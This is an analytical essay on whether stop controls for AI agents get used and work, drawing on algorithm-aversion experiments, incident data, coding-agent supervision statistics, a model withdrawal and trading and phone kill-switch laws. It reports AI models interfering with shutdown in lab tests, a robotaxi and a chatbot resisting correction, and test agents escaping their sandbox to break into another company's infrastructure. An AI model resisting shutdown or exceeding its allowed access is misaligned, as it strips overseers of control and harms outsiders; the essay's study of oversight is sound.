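Onyx Security's claim that companies restrict agents they can't stop has a parallel in laboratory research. Psychologists and economists have given people an imperfect algorithm, let only some of them change its output, and counted how many chose to use it. Other researchers have studied whether people with the power to intervene use it well. The case for a stop mandate depends on both results, because a control can reassure buyers but still prevent no harm if nobody uses it in time.

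### The power to change a forecast

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, paid people to predict how high school students had scored on a standardised maths test. In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory saw nine facts about each of 20 students and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They chose between their own judgement and a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. If they chose the model, some had to accept all its forecasts, while others could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles, or overrule 10 of the 20. A second experiment, with 816 people online, tested smaller adjustments.

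*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 280 people who predicted hourly bike rentals. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) used a pricing game in which participants acted as competing firms. One group of 100 could hand all pricing to an algorithm for a whole game, while another 100 could take its recommendations and override them in any round.

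| Experiment | Control offered | Chose the algorithm without control | Chose it with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, first experiment | Adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 32% | 76% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, first experiment | Overrule 10 of 20 forecasts | 32% | 73% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, second experiment | Adjust each forecast by up to 2, 5 or 10 percentiles | 47% | 70% |
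| Bohlen and colleagues | Adjust each forecast by up to 50 bikes | 51% | 74% |
| Normann and colleagues | Override any price | 53% | 82% |

Giving people control over an algorithm increased its use by 23 to 44 percentage points. The pricing result probably overstates the effect, since participants who could override the algorithm lost nothing by accepting its recommendations and then ignoring them. The forecasting experiments are more convincing because participants who chose the model had to keep their forecasts close to the model's.

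When Dietvorst and colleagues let people adjust a model's forecasts by at most 2 percentiles, 68% chose to use the model, compared with 71% when the limit was 10. A change of 2 percentiles does little to correct a model that is typically wrong by 17.5, so people seem to have wanted some control, even if it was too little to fix the errors. If buyers of AI agents are similar, a supplier could reassure them with a stop function that gives them little control.

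Explaining how the model worked had much less effect than giving participants control. Bohlen and colleagues showed some participants how weather and time of day affected the forecasts, and 64% of them chose the model, compared with 60% of those who saw no explanation. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

The evidence on whether the preference lasts is mixed. In a third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, 818 people made ten forecasts, learned how well they had done, and then chose a method for ten more. Of those who could adjust the model in the first round, 30% chose to use it without adjustments in the second, compared with 12% of those who could not. Having control apparently made them trust the model more. But in the pricing game, people used the algorithm less as they gained experience, even if they could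 override it.

The override did not raise the firms' profits in that game either. With it, market prices were about a fifth lower than when participants set every price themselves. Since production cost nothing and customers bought a fixed quantity, lower prices meant lower combined profits. The algorithm had learned to cooperate with a rival to keep prices high, and participants who overrode it often broke that cooperation. The lower prices would benefit customers, but not a firm that bought the software to raise its profits.

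### From a forecast to an agent

Adjusting a forecast is more like overriding an output under the AI Act than interrupting a system. The participants could consider each forecast before it counted, and changing one did not affect the others. Stopping the recruitment agent halts every application at once and may leave only some of the letters sent. A recruiter who is willing to correct individual scores might still hesitate to stop the agent.

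In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants chose to verify the AI's work in 59% of 392 trials, rejected its help in 29% and delegated fully in 12%. Even when they reported high trust, they kept control 79% of the time. A retailer that trusts its recruitment agent may therefore want to approve its letters.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 US adults, found a similar preference. Many respondents were willing to let AI do much of a task if people kept oversight, approval or the final decision. Willingness varied considerably between areas of life, and people who expected to save money were keener to automate. But respondents gave up nothing by asking for control, so the results don't show how many would have refused an agent without it.

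Other experiments compare one form of control with another. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers approved or denied an agent's proposed actions using one of four screens. Two of the screens contained the same facts, but only one organised them around the combined consequences of the agent's actions. This experiment can help a supplier build a better approval screen, but it can't show whether offering one attracts users, because every participant had one.

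The stakes can also be artificial. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) let people edit an agent's plan and take part in carrying it out. The tasks included currency transactions, but the agent worked in a simulation, so no real money was at risk.

### Recruiters who knew the AI could discriminate

In the staffing example, the stop loses money if it catches too few failures, and the number it catches depends on more than whether the recruiter has access to a button.

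*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants, either for a job or for a loan, and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done arithmetic or played a game about repaying money. The professionals earned more if the people they chose had performed well.

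One group worked without AI. A second received advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. A third received advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

The warning didn't make the professionals more sceptical. They were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Without AI they had slightly favoured women, but with the generic model they discriminated against women. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

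The professionals often ignored advice that would have earned them more money. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than excessive trust. The discriminatory advice still influenced the professionals' choices, however.

Pay may explain part of this. Most participants would have earned more by following either model than they did by using their own judgement, so the experiment rewarded performance and not fairness. In later interviews, professionals said they put their company's interests before their own view of what was fair. A recruiter judged by her manager on how quickly she fills vacancies has a similar reason to leave an agent running when she has doubts about it.

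Participants could not switch the AI off. The experiment shows how professionals respond to questionable advice on individual applicants. Such advice is harder to recognise than 600 blank scores in a row.

### Ben Green's critique

The wider evidence on overseers is also discouraging. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills and guidance documents and compared the role they give human overseers with research on how people behave. He concluded that people can't reliably perform that role.

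Some overseers defer to the system, and may follow bad advice or fail to act because it raised no alarm. Police in London, for example, judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Others intervene badly. US judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The override rate is therefore a poor measure of how well people oversee a system.

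In a more encouraging example that Green cites, staff using a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors. His evidence also concerns judgements on individual cases, whereas people usually stop a system because of a pattern of failures. A pattern may be easier to see than a single error, but only if someone is looking at more than one case at a time.

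His second objection, which bears more directly on mandates, is that an oversight rule can make a faulty system seem safe enough to buy and then shift the blame to its operator. If the recruitment agent wrongly rejected 600 people, the retailer might blame the recruiter for not pressing stop, even though the software firm introduced the fault and her managers gave her 1,000 applications to watch. Green would instead require a government agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and win public approval before starting.

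### Training, time and authority

Defenders of human oversight can reply that results from badly prepared overseers are weak evidence about well-prepared ones. The AI Act requires deployers to choose overseers with suitable training and authority. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study said they lacked experience with AI, feedback on their decisions and guidance on when to override a recommendation. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends training, clear guidelines and giving decision-makers data on their own performance. These proposals are sensible, but the experiment didn't test them; it compared types of AI advice.

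Green cites research in which people continued to defer to automated systems even after training and explicit instructions to check them. Training may still have reduced the problem. A fixed trigger, such as the count of blank scores, would probably help the recruiter more than a general course on AI bias, because it leaves her less to judge.

Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they paid less attention as an agent's permission requests became familiar, and that time pressure made this worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 of them, users had let the agent approve its own actions, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't make the consequences clear. The sample includes only reported problems, so it can't show how often review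 succeeds.

Checking each of 600 rejections for 30 seconds would take the recruiter five hours. The retailer could give her that time or have her check only a sample. Simply adding more approval requests would probably make her less careful.

Giving people more authority to change a model's forecasts doesn't always improve accuracy. In the second round of Dietvorst and colleagues' third experiment, people who could adjust the forecasts by at most 10 percentiles were wrong by 17.9 percentiles on average, compared with 20.3 for those who could change them freely. The limit stopped people from making good forecasts much worse. Those who relied on their own judgement were wrong by 24.5 percentiles.

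A retailer shouldn't apply that limit to the stop control. Dietvorst and colleagues note that large corrections can improve accuracy when people have information the model lacks. A recruiter who opens a scanned CV and finds two pages of work experience knows that a blank score is wrong, and she needs the authority to halt the agent.

Any test of the recruiter's performance should also count needless stops. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) is a good model because it measures both the share of an agent's unauthorised actions that people block and the share of necessary actions that the agent completes. A recruiter who halted the agent every morning would block most unauthorised actions but also keep the agent from completing many necessary ones.

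### When the system resists the stop

All of this assumes that the agent stops when the recruiter tells it to. In laboratory tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. A stop button is therefore weaker evidence that the agent will stop, although the tests don't show how often such interference would happen in ordinary business software.

Certification should require testing the stop button while the agent is in the middle of a task, when interference would matter most. Checking that the button exists, or pressing it while the agent is idle, isn't enough. The test with dummy rejections should also check that no other tool continues the work and that the agent can't restart itself. A pass is weak evidence about a new language model, which may behave differently even if the button is the same.

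### From a participant to a purchasing department

The forecasting experiments support the claim that people are more willing to rely on an imperfect algorithm if they can change its output. They are much weaker evidence about what a company will buy, because the participants were mostly deciding how to earn a small bonus. Dietvorst and colleagues call for research with professional forecasters.

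A retailer's decision involves more people and more money. The recruiter may want a stop control, but the finance director may prefer the cheaper agent and the IT department may insist on one that works with the existing personnel database. The retailer can also try the product for a month before signing. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), by contrast, none of the 20 participants had used a comparable agent before, so their first reactions might not last.

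The experiments on forecasts and prices also offered control for free and gave participants only one algorithm, so they can't show how much anyone would pay for control or whether a buyer would switch suppliers to get it. Even if being able to stop its agent led the retailer to use it more, the software firm might not earn more. Under a flat monthly subscription, the firm receives the same fee whether the agent sends 600 letters by itself or only drafts them.

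## Evidence from deployed systems

People seldom stop a deployed AI system while it is causing harm. Perez studied 1,213 incidents from a public database and found that nothing interrupted the system in 972 of them, or about 80%. Supporters of a stop mandate hope to lower that share, so it matters why nobody stopped those systems.

### How Perez coded the incidents

The AI Incident Database, maintained by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, catalogues alleged AI harms and near misses. Perez took the 1,480 incidents listed in May 2026, used 80 to develop his categories, and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 without access to each other's answers. They classified each incident by whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. AI was incidental in 187 cases, which left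 1,213.

The models' labels matched on whether AI was central in 91% of incidents, on what had stopped the system in 80%, and on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Some of these matches are due to chance, since two coders who both answer "no stop" most of the time will often match. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, runs from 0 for chance-level agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.46 for what had stopped the system and 0.32 for feasibility.

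Perez settled some disagreements between the models himself and the rest by rules. The last rule resolved any remaining dispute against his thesis. He fixed the categories before the coding began. He registered the rules after both models had finished and he had looked at a preview of 200 incidents, but before he applied them to the whole set. He also rechecked 24 difficult or serious incidents on which the models had agreed and changed five, so two models can evidently make the same mistake. Still, 82.6% of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically had no stop, so the main result doesn't depend on how he resolved disputes.

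In the remaining 241 incidents, something did interrupt the system.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's own decision, such as withdrawing the product | 76 |
| An order from a government or agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider that cut the system off | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

Built-in technical stops were the least common, at 13% of the 32 cases. This category covers only systems that cut themselves off, and Perez counts decisions by people separately, so the low figure is weaker evidence against stop buttons than it appears. When Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016, its staff must have used some technical control, but Perez counts the case as a company decision. He would probably count a recruiter who pressed stop on the recruitment agent the same way.

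The 80% needs similar care because it describes only reported harms, so nobody can use it to estimate how often a stop control fails. If the recruiter had halted the agent after two wrong emails, no journalist would have written about it, and the database would not include the incident. Perez also doesn't count withdrawing a system after the harm is complete as a stop. In 2016 a security robot in a Californian shopping mall hit a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the case counts as "no stop".

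### What a button would have changed

Perez judged that all 972 unstopped incidents could in principle have been stopped. In 340 of them, somebody had the means to stop the system and didn't use it. In 506, the technology existed but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to require or carry out a stop. In the remaining 126, the technical means were missing.

His example of a legal gap is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. US courts used it for years in bail and sentencing decisions, although researchers had documented its inaccuracy and racial skew. Adding a stop button would have changed nothing, because anyone running the software could already have switched it off, and neither the courts that heard challenges nor any other institution halted it.

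A mandate that requires only a button would have supplied the missing element in at most 126 of the 972 incidents (13%), and even that is an overestimate. In a fatal crash in 2016, a Tesla's cameras failed to distinguish a white lorry from the bright sky. The car lacked a way to detect the hazard in time, and a button can't help a driver who is unaware of the danger.

The legal share depends heavily on how Perez treated AI-generated content. His coding rules count every deepfake or other fabricated item spread through platforms as a legal gap, because he thinks the main thing missing is a duty to remove such content that works across borders. He acknowledges that nobody can reliably screen it in advance, so another researcher might call the gap technical. A text search of the two models' explanations suggests that both relied on this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. Counting those 249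 as technical lowers the legal share from 80% to 41%, while excluding them lowers it to 67%. Perez's own check changes only the 78 cases in which the rule settled a disagreement, and gives a minimum legal share of 68%.

The convention matters less for a business agent, because few agent incidents involve fabricated content. Perez's agentic category also includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots. The table combines his published counts with his stop rates for each type of system.

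| Type of system | Not stopped | Stop available but unused | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 728 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 162 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 82 | 47 | 5 | 30 |

In 30 of the 35 cases where an agentic system had no available stop, the missing element was technical. This is the best support in the data for requiring suppliers to build a stop capability. However, 15 of the 30 involved vehicles and eight involved robots. Only six involved software agents, which is too few to say much about products like the recruitment agent.

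The column for unused stops is a bigger problem for supporters of a stop button. In 47 of the 82 agentic incidents that nobody stopped, somebody already had a way to stop the system. That number may be too high, because the models' labels often differed on whether a stop was unused or absent, and Perez's last rule counted the disputed cases as unused. The classification by autonomy is also the least reliable part of his data. Still, only a large error would remove the pattern, which matches the experiments in which people failed to act on bad advice. A mandate for agents should therefore also specify who watches the system, when they should stop it, and that they can do so without further permission.

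Agentic systems were stopped in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for other systems. Perez can't tell whether this is because people are warier of autonomous machines or because those machines are more dangerous. Resistance to a stop was very rare, with two cases in 1,213: a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and the chatbot Grok, which in 2025 kept inserting a political topic into its answers after its operators first tried to correct it. Most of the incidents involved systems much less capable than today's agents, so they are weak evidence about how often new systems will resist.

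### How experienced users supervise a coding agent

Incident records do not cover ordinary use, in which buyers decide how much work to delegate. The security firm Onyx claims that companies delegate more to agents they can stop. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closest to testing this claim at scale. It covers Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software for a programmer.

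At the time of the study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Users could switch to automatic approval, and they could interrupt the agent while it worked. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with about 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent after an instruction), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

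As Onyx's claim predicts, experienced users stopped checking every step and relied more on stepping in when something went wrong. In the recruitment example, the recruiter would no longer approve each letter but would watch the scores and halt the agent after 20 blank scores in a row.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* makes less of the increase, stressing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both readings are fair, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but more than 90% of turns still ran without interruption. Some of the increase would also be expected from the change of method, because a user who approves each action can object by refusing the next one and has less need to interrupt.

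The study doesn't prove that the ability to interrupt caused the wider delegation, because every user had it. Differences in skill could also explain it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that an instruction from a novice led to about five actions by the agent, compared with 12 for an expert. Somebody who gives clearer instructions can safely delegate more even if the stop control is poor. Users who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, and nervous users may have left long before. Anthropic adds that some users may simply have been adjusting the default to suit themselves.

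Few of the interruptions look like emergencies. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. A supplier could reasonably conclude that customers value an interrupt control for everyday convenience. That is a commercial reason to build one, but the figures provide little evidence about demand for a safe halt.

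Some suppliers also sell highly autonomous agents that users can't easily interrupt. Staufer and colleagues found that users of five of the 30 agents in their index, including two of the five browser agents, couldn't easily intervene between sending a request and the end of the task. Those products still reached the market, though customers may be using them only for minor tasks.

Programmers can usually undo a coding agent's mistakes by restoring an earlier version of a file, but the retailer can't unsend a rejection. In a separate sample of nearly a million agent actions by Anthropic's business customers, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Almost half of the actions were in software engineering. Much of the recruitment agent's work would therefore consist of irreversible actions, which are rare in these data.

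Since August 2026 the same measurements have been harder to interpret, because a session without manual approval may show only that the user kept the default settings. On 14 August, Anthropic began replacing manual approval with an automated check as the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. The check blocks actions it classes as dangerous and allows the rest. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

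Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change by how people used the previous default. Users approved 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks bypassed. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and planted one clearly dangerous command among the requests. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time and did worse as sessions got longer, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. These are Anthropic's own figures, and the testers weren't protecting their own projects. But the decline over a session fits what programmers told interviewers about losing attention as requests became familiar.

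One customer's experience supports a version of Onyx's claim. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted the automated check because constant requests were pushing its engineers to bypass permissions entirely. A safeguard that interrupts people less may be worth more to a buyer than one that gives them more chances to intervene. But this is a single example from a marketing page, and the safeguard is an automatic block rather than a button that a person presses.

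A supplier could test whether a fast stop control leads customers to let an agent do more unsupervised work. It could randomly assign half of its new customers an agent that halts within a second and the other half an agent that finishes its current task first. If the first group allowed more unsupervised work after 100 sessions, the stop control would be the likely reason.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

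A government caused the largest recent stoppage of a working AI product. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, was available only to selected security teams and infrastructure operators, according to Perez.

Three days later, at 5:21pm Eastern Time, Anthropic received an export-control directive suspending access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards and considered the problem minor. It disabled both models for every customer that day and left its other models running.

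An Axios headline that Perez cites put the time allowed at 90 minutes. Anthropic couldn't complete the withdrawal alone. The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why* relays a Reuters report that Amazon Web Services, which resells the models, confirmed a request from Anthropic to revoke access in all regions. A developer may therefore need a cloud company's help to withdraw even a model it controls.

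The models returned in stages. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that the government authorised a partial return of Mythos 5 a few days before the end of June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. Perez reports that Anthropic had by then trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the bypass. He notes that this was an orderly restart based on evidence, which almost no stop law requires. But Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, was less impressed and called the settlement a fragile truce.

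Customers first had to find out whether they were using the suspended models. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to look for internal tools, sales platforms and customer-facing systems that called either model. It also advised them to check model names, automatic routing and fallback settings, because software that always adopts the newest model could have switched to Fable 5 without anyone deciding to. A retailer whose recruitment agent updated this way might not have known which model it used until the agent stopped.

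This was a law firm's advice, not a record of what customers did. The easiest response was probably to move to Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model that remained available, because it required no new supplier. Customers could also have switched to a competitor, waited or returned to manual work. Only usage records from Anthropic and its rivals would show how many chose each option and whether those who left came back.

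### Why revenue can't settle the question

Comparing Anthropic's revenue before and after June would not reliably show whether customers mind a supplier-held switch.

Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days before the outage, so there is almost no earlier data for comparison. The product also changed. RANE's *Anthropic to restore access to Fable 5 AI model* (2026) notes that, after its return, Fable 5 handed some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to Opus 4.8. A programmer who cancelled in July might have done so because of that change rather than the outage. Customers who switched to Opus 4.8 during the outage were still paying Anthropic, so the company's total revenue could have stayed level while Fable 5 earned nothing. OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, wasn't operating normally either, because it had delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request and released it only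 in July.

Total revenue can be a very misleading measure of an interruption's effect. Suppose 100 companies, all paying the same amount, used the model before the withdrawal. Twenty left for a rival, and ten of those returned. News coverage then attracted 30 new customers curious about a model that had worried the government. Revenue is now 20% higher, even though the interruption permanently drove away 10% of the original customers.

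The June episode could reveal how much buyers dislike losing a working product, and so what they might pay for a second model or a continuity clause. Because no customer used a stop control in June, even perfect figures would not show whether buyers would pay for a control of their own, which is the question a stop mandate raises.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing internal testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents running took part. Perez recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion through its own defences, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

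OpenAI presumably could have halted its test at any time, but it first had to know that something was wrong. A faster stop control would have made no difference in the days before it knew. Hugging Face had no control over the agents and could only protect its own systems. This is an unusually clear case of a loss falling on an outsider, because OpenAI was testing the agents rather than selling them, so no purchase contract could have given Hugging Face a right to stop them.

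The incident could still have affected contracts, since a company that read about it might ask its supplier harder questions. However, the known changes were not necessarily responses to it. The insurance wording firm Verisk introduced its AI exclusions in January, six months before the incident. Anthropic made its automated check the default in August, but it had already spent several months testing the feature.

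The September version of the GSA clause gave the government a broader right to suspend an AI product than the June draft did. The intrusion happened between the two versions, but suppliers also submitted comments in that period, and the government was still fighting Anthropic in court over control of the company's models. The timing alone therefore can't identify the cause of the change.

In September, Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators employee-level access and a right to publish, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Perez notes that the arrangement is voluntary and concerns the pace of development. It does not give customers a right to halt an agent, and neither do the bills introduced in Congress since July unless they pass.

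The intrusion's commercial effect would be easiest to see in documents that companies renew every year. If an insurer first added a question about stop controls to its application form in autumn 2026, and cited the Hugging Face incident as the reason in its guidance to brokers, that would be much better evidence than a new clause with no explanation. A contract renewed with the same supplier, in which the only change was a requirement for a tested way to halt the system, would be better still, because the supplier could say what it had conceded and at what price.

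## Earlier safety mandates in other industries

Stop clauses in AI contracts are too new to have a track record, but trading, mobile phones, railways and construction have older safety requirements with known results. Trading software is the closest match to AI agents because it also acts faster than people can check it and can cause large losses within minutes.

### Kill functionality in trading

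Since January 2018, Article 12 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel some or all of their unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency. The article, reproduced in *Resilience of Trading Systems*, calls this ability "kill functionality".

An unexecuted order is an offer to buy or sell that no other trader has accepted yet. Completed trades stand, as the recruitment agent's 200 sent emails would, and only the 50 queued letters resemble unexecuted orders. Article 12 doesn't itself require the firm to switch off the algorithm, which could place new orders a second after the firm cancelled the old ones.

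The trading rule is more exact than the AI Act's stop provision because it specifies what the firm must cancel and how fast. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order. Otherwise, it couldn't cancel one faulty algorithm's orders and leave the rest in place.

*Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, addresses whether a firm must connect its systems so that a single button cancels all its orders. ESMA first states that the firm must be able to cancel any or all outstanding orders immediately. Firms assess their own compliance, as most providers of high-risk AI will.

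At least one supplier has added a product feature in response to the EU rule. CQG's *Emergency Controls*, part of the manual for its trading software, describes a page where users can cancel orders by customer, account, trader or algorithm. The software asks for confirmation first. Some of the AI platforms in Staufer and colleagues' index are less selective and can only stop all of a customer's agents at once.

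EU law requires algorithmic trading firms to be able to cancel their open orders, so their suppliers have a strong reason to offer this feature, though one manual can't show that they all do. The firms pay for it through software fees or by building it themselves. The benefit is harder to measure, because nobody knows what the cancelled orders would have cost.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The US market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. Brokers must review the controls every year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

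The rule had applied for more than a year when Knight Capital, a broker responsible for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost control of its order router on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, reconstructed the failure in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

In 2003 Knight had stopped using one of the router's functions but left its code in place. In 2005 it moved the code that checked whether an order was complete, and didn't retest the function. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new software reused the signal that had once activated the old function. When the market opened, the eighth server ran the old function, which kept sending orders because the completion check no longer stopped it.

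Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

Knight's staff had several chances to intervene. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw unusual positions building up as trading began. The account that held them had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders.

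Knight also had no procedure for halting the router and no guidance on when to disconnect it. Its engineers tried to repair the program while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new software from the seven working servers, which then began to malfunction too.

Knight could have built an automatic stop, since one of its trading groups already had some strategies that shut down when they reached a loss limit. The error gave some investors worse prices and others better ones, but Knight itself bore a loss large enough to threaten the company. In the staffing example, a company that bears the loss itself buys a stop if the risk is high enough. Knight never considered in its reviews that the router might malfunction, so it could not have weighed that risk. Buyers of AI agents may fail to ask for a stop for the same reason.

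Knight had responded to the market access rule mostly with paperwork. In its compliance review, the firm listed its existing controls, confirmed that they worked and concluded that it met the rule. Its written description of those controls remained incomplete for nearly a year after the deadline. Employees disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate a control or only to confirm that it existed. The chief executive then certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, without certifying that its controls complied.

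Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was under 3% of the trading loss, so it probably mattered little to Knight compared with the loss itself. A single failure can't show how many accidents the rule prevented at other brokers. But a software firm assessing its own recruitment agent could easily make the same mistake by confirming that the stop button works without checking what happens to the queued letters.

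### Phone locks

Smartphone "kill switch" laws look like a clearer success. A kill switch lets the owner of a stolen phone disable it remotely, which makes it less valuable to a thief. Apple introduced its version, Activation Lock, in September 2013. Reactivating a disabled phone requires the owner's Apple ID and password.

Minnesota passed a smartphone kill-switch law in May 2014, and California passed a stricter one that August, according to Bustle's *Why iPhone Thefts Are Dropping Around The World*. California's law covers smartphones made from July 2015 onwards and sold in the state, and it lets owners turn the lock off (Morgan Lewis, 2014). During setup, the phone must prompt the user to enable the lock as the default setting, according to eWEEK.

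Manufacturers adopted the technology quickly and well beyond the two states. In April 2014, before either law had passed, Google, Samsung and other manufacturers joined Apple and the largest US carriers in promising to add it to new phones, according to an article reposted by MacSurfer. All the major manufacturers then chose to apply California's requirements nationwide, according to FindLaw. Limiting the lock to phones sold in California would have saved them little, because the lock is software and costs almost nothing to copy onto another phone.

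Theft fell sharply, but much of the fall came before California's law took effect in July 2015.

| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Smartphone thefts in the United States | 2013 to 2014 | –32% |
| iPhone thefts in London | From September 2013 to early 2015 | –50% |
| iPhone thefts in San Francisco | From September 2013 to early 2015 | –40% |
| iPhone thefts in New York | From September 2013 to early 2015 | –25% |
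| All phone robberies in New York | From September 2013 to early 2015 | –16% |
| Phone owners in England and Wales who had a phone stolen | 2013/14 to 2014/15 surveys | 1.7% to 1.2% |

PhoneArena's *As new kill-switch bill becomes law in California* gives the national US figure, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Cellphone 'kill switch' leads to sharp declines in theft* gives the iPhone figures. WNYC's *Robbers Are Grabbing Fewer Smartphones* (2015) gives the figure for all phones in New York. If both New York figures cover the same kinds of crime, thefts of other brands fell by less than 16%, which suggests Apple's lock made a difference.

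The national decline followed a sharp rise. Farrell (2015), in *Preventing phone theft and robbery*, cites estimates of 1.6 million US smartphone thefts in 2012 and 3.1 million in 2013. The 2014 figure of 2.1 million was still above the 2012 level, and part of the fall may have been a return to normal after an unusually bad year.

The figures for England and Wales come from the Behavioural Insights Team's *Reducing Mobile Phone Theft and Improving Security* (2016), written with the British government. It concludes that the manufacturers' security features probably played a significant part in the fall in phone theft, but that nobody can be certain. Overall crime had also fallen by more than a quarter since 2010. In London, Apple's share of stolen phones rose from 56% to 59%, even though its phones had the lock. Apple may have had more customers by then, and Samsung had also introduced a lock.

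San Francisco's district attorney later credited California's law with a 50% fall in smartphone robberies, according to Slashdot's *Do Kill Switches Deter Cellphone Theft?*. He measured from the peak in 2013, so his figure includes about two years before the law applied. Larceny of all kinds in the city also fell 8% between 2015 and 2016.

The locks therefore probably reduced theft, but the data don't show that the laws caused all of the reduction. Manufacturers may have acted partly because officials in New York, San Francisco and London had been pressing them since June 2013, so the prospect of a law could have had an effect before any law existed. The default setting was probably the laws' most useful addition. In the British survey for 2014/15, only 21% of phone owners said they had installed an app to lock their phone remotely, though some may not have counted a built-in lock.

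Later evidence also shows the limits of the technology. The Metropolitan Police's *Met Police urges phone manufacturers to fix security issues fuelling thefts* describes a sample of more than 4,000 iPhones stolen in London. Activation Lock was on for 70% of them, yet 84% later connected to Apple's network, mostly from abroad, so at least 54% had the lock on and still reconnected. Reconnecting doesn't prove that a phone worked normally, but thieves were evidently still finding buyers.

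### Why blacklisting phones achieved less

Long before kill switches, phone networks cut off stolen phones by refusing them service. Every handset has a 15-digit identity number, which a network can check against a list of stolen phones. Networks have been able to share these lists through an international database since 1996.

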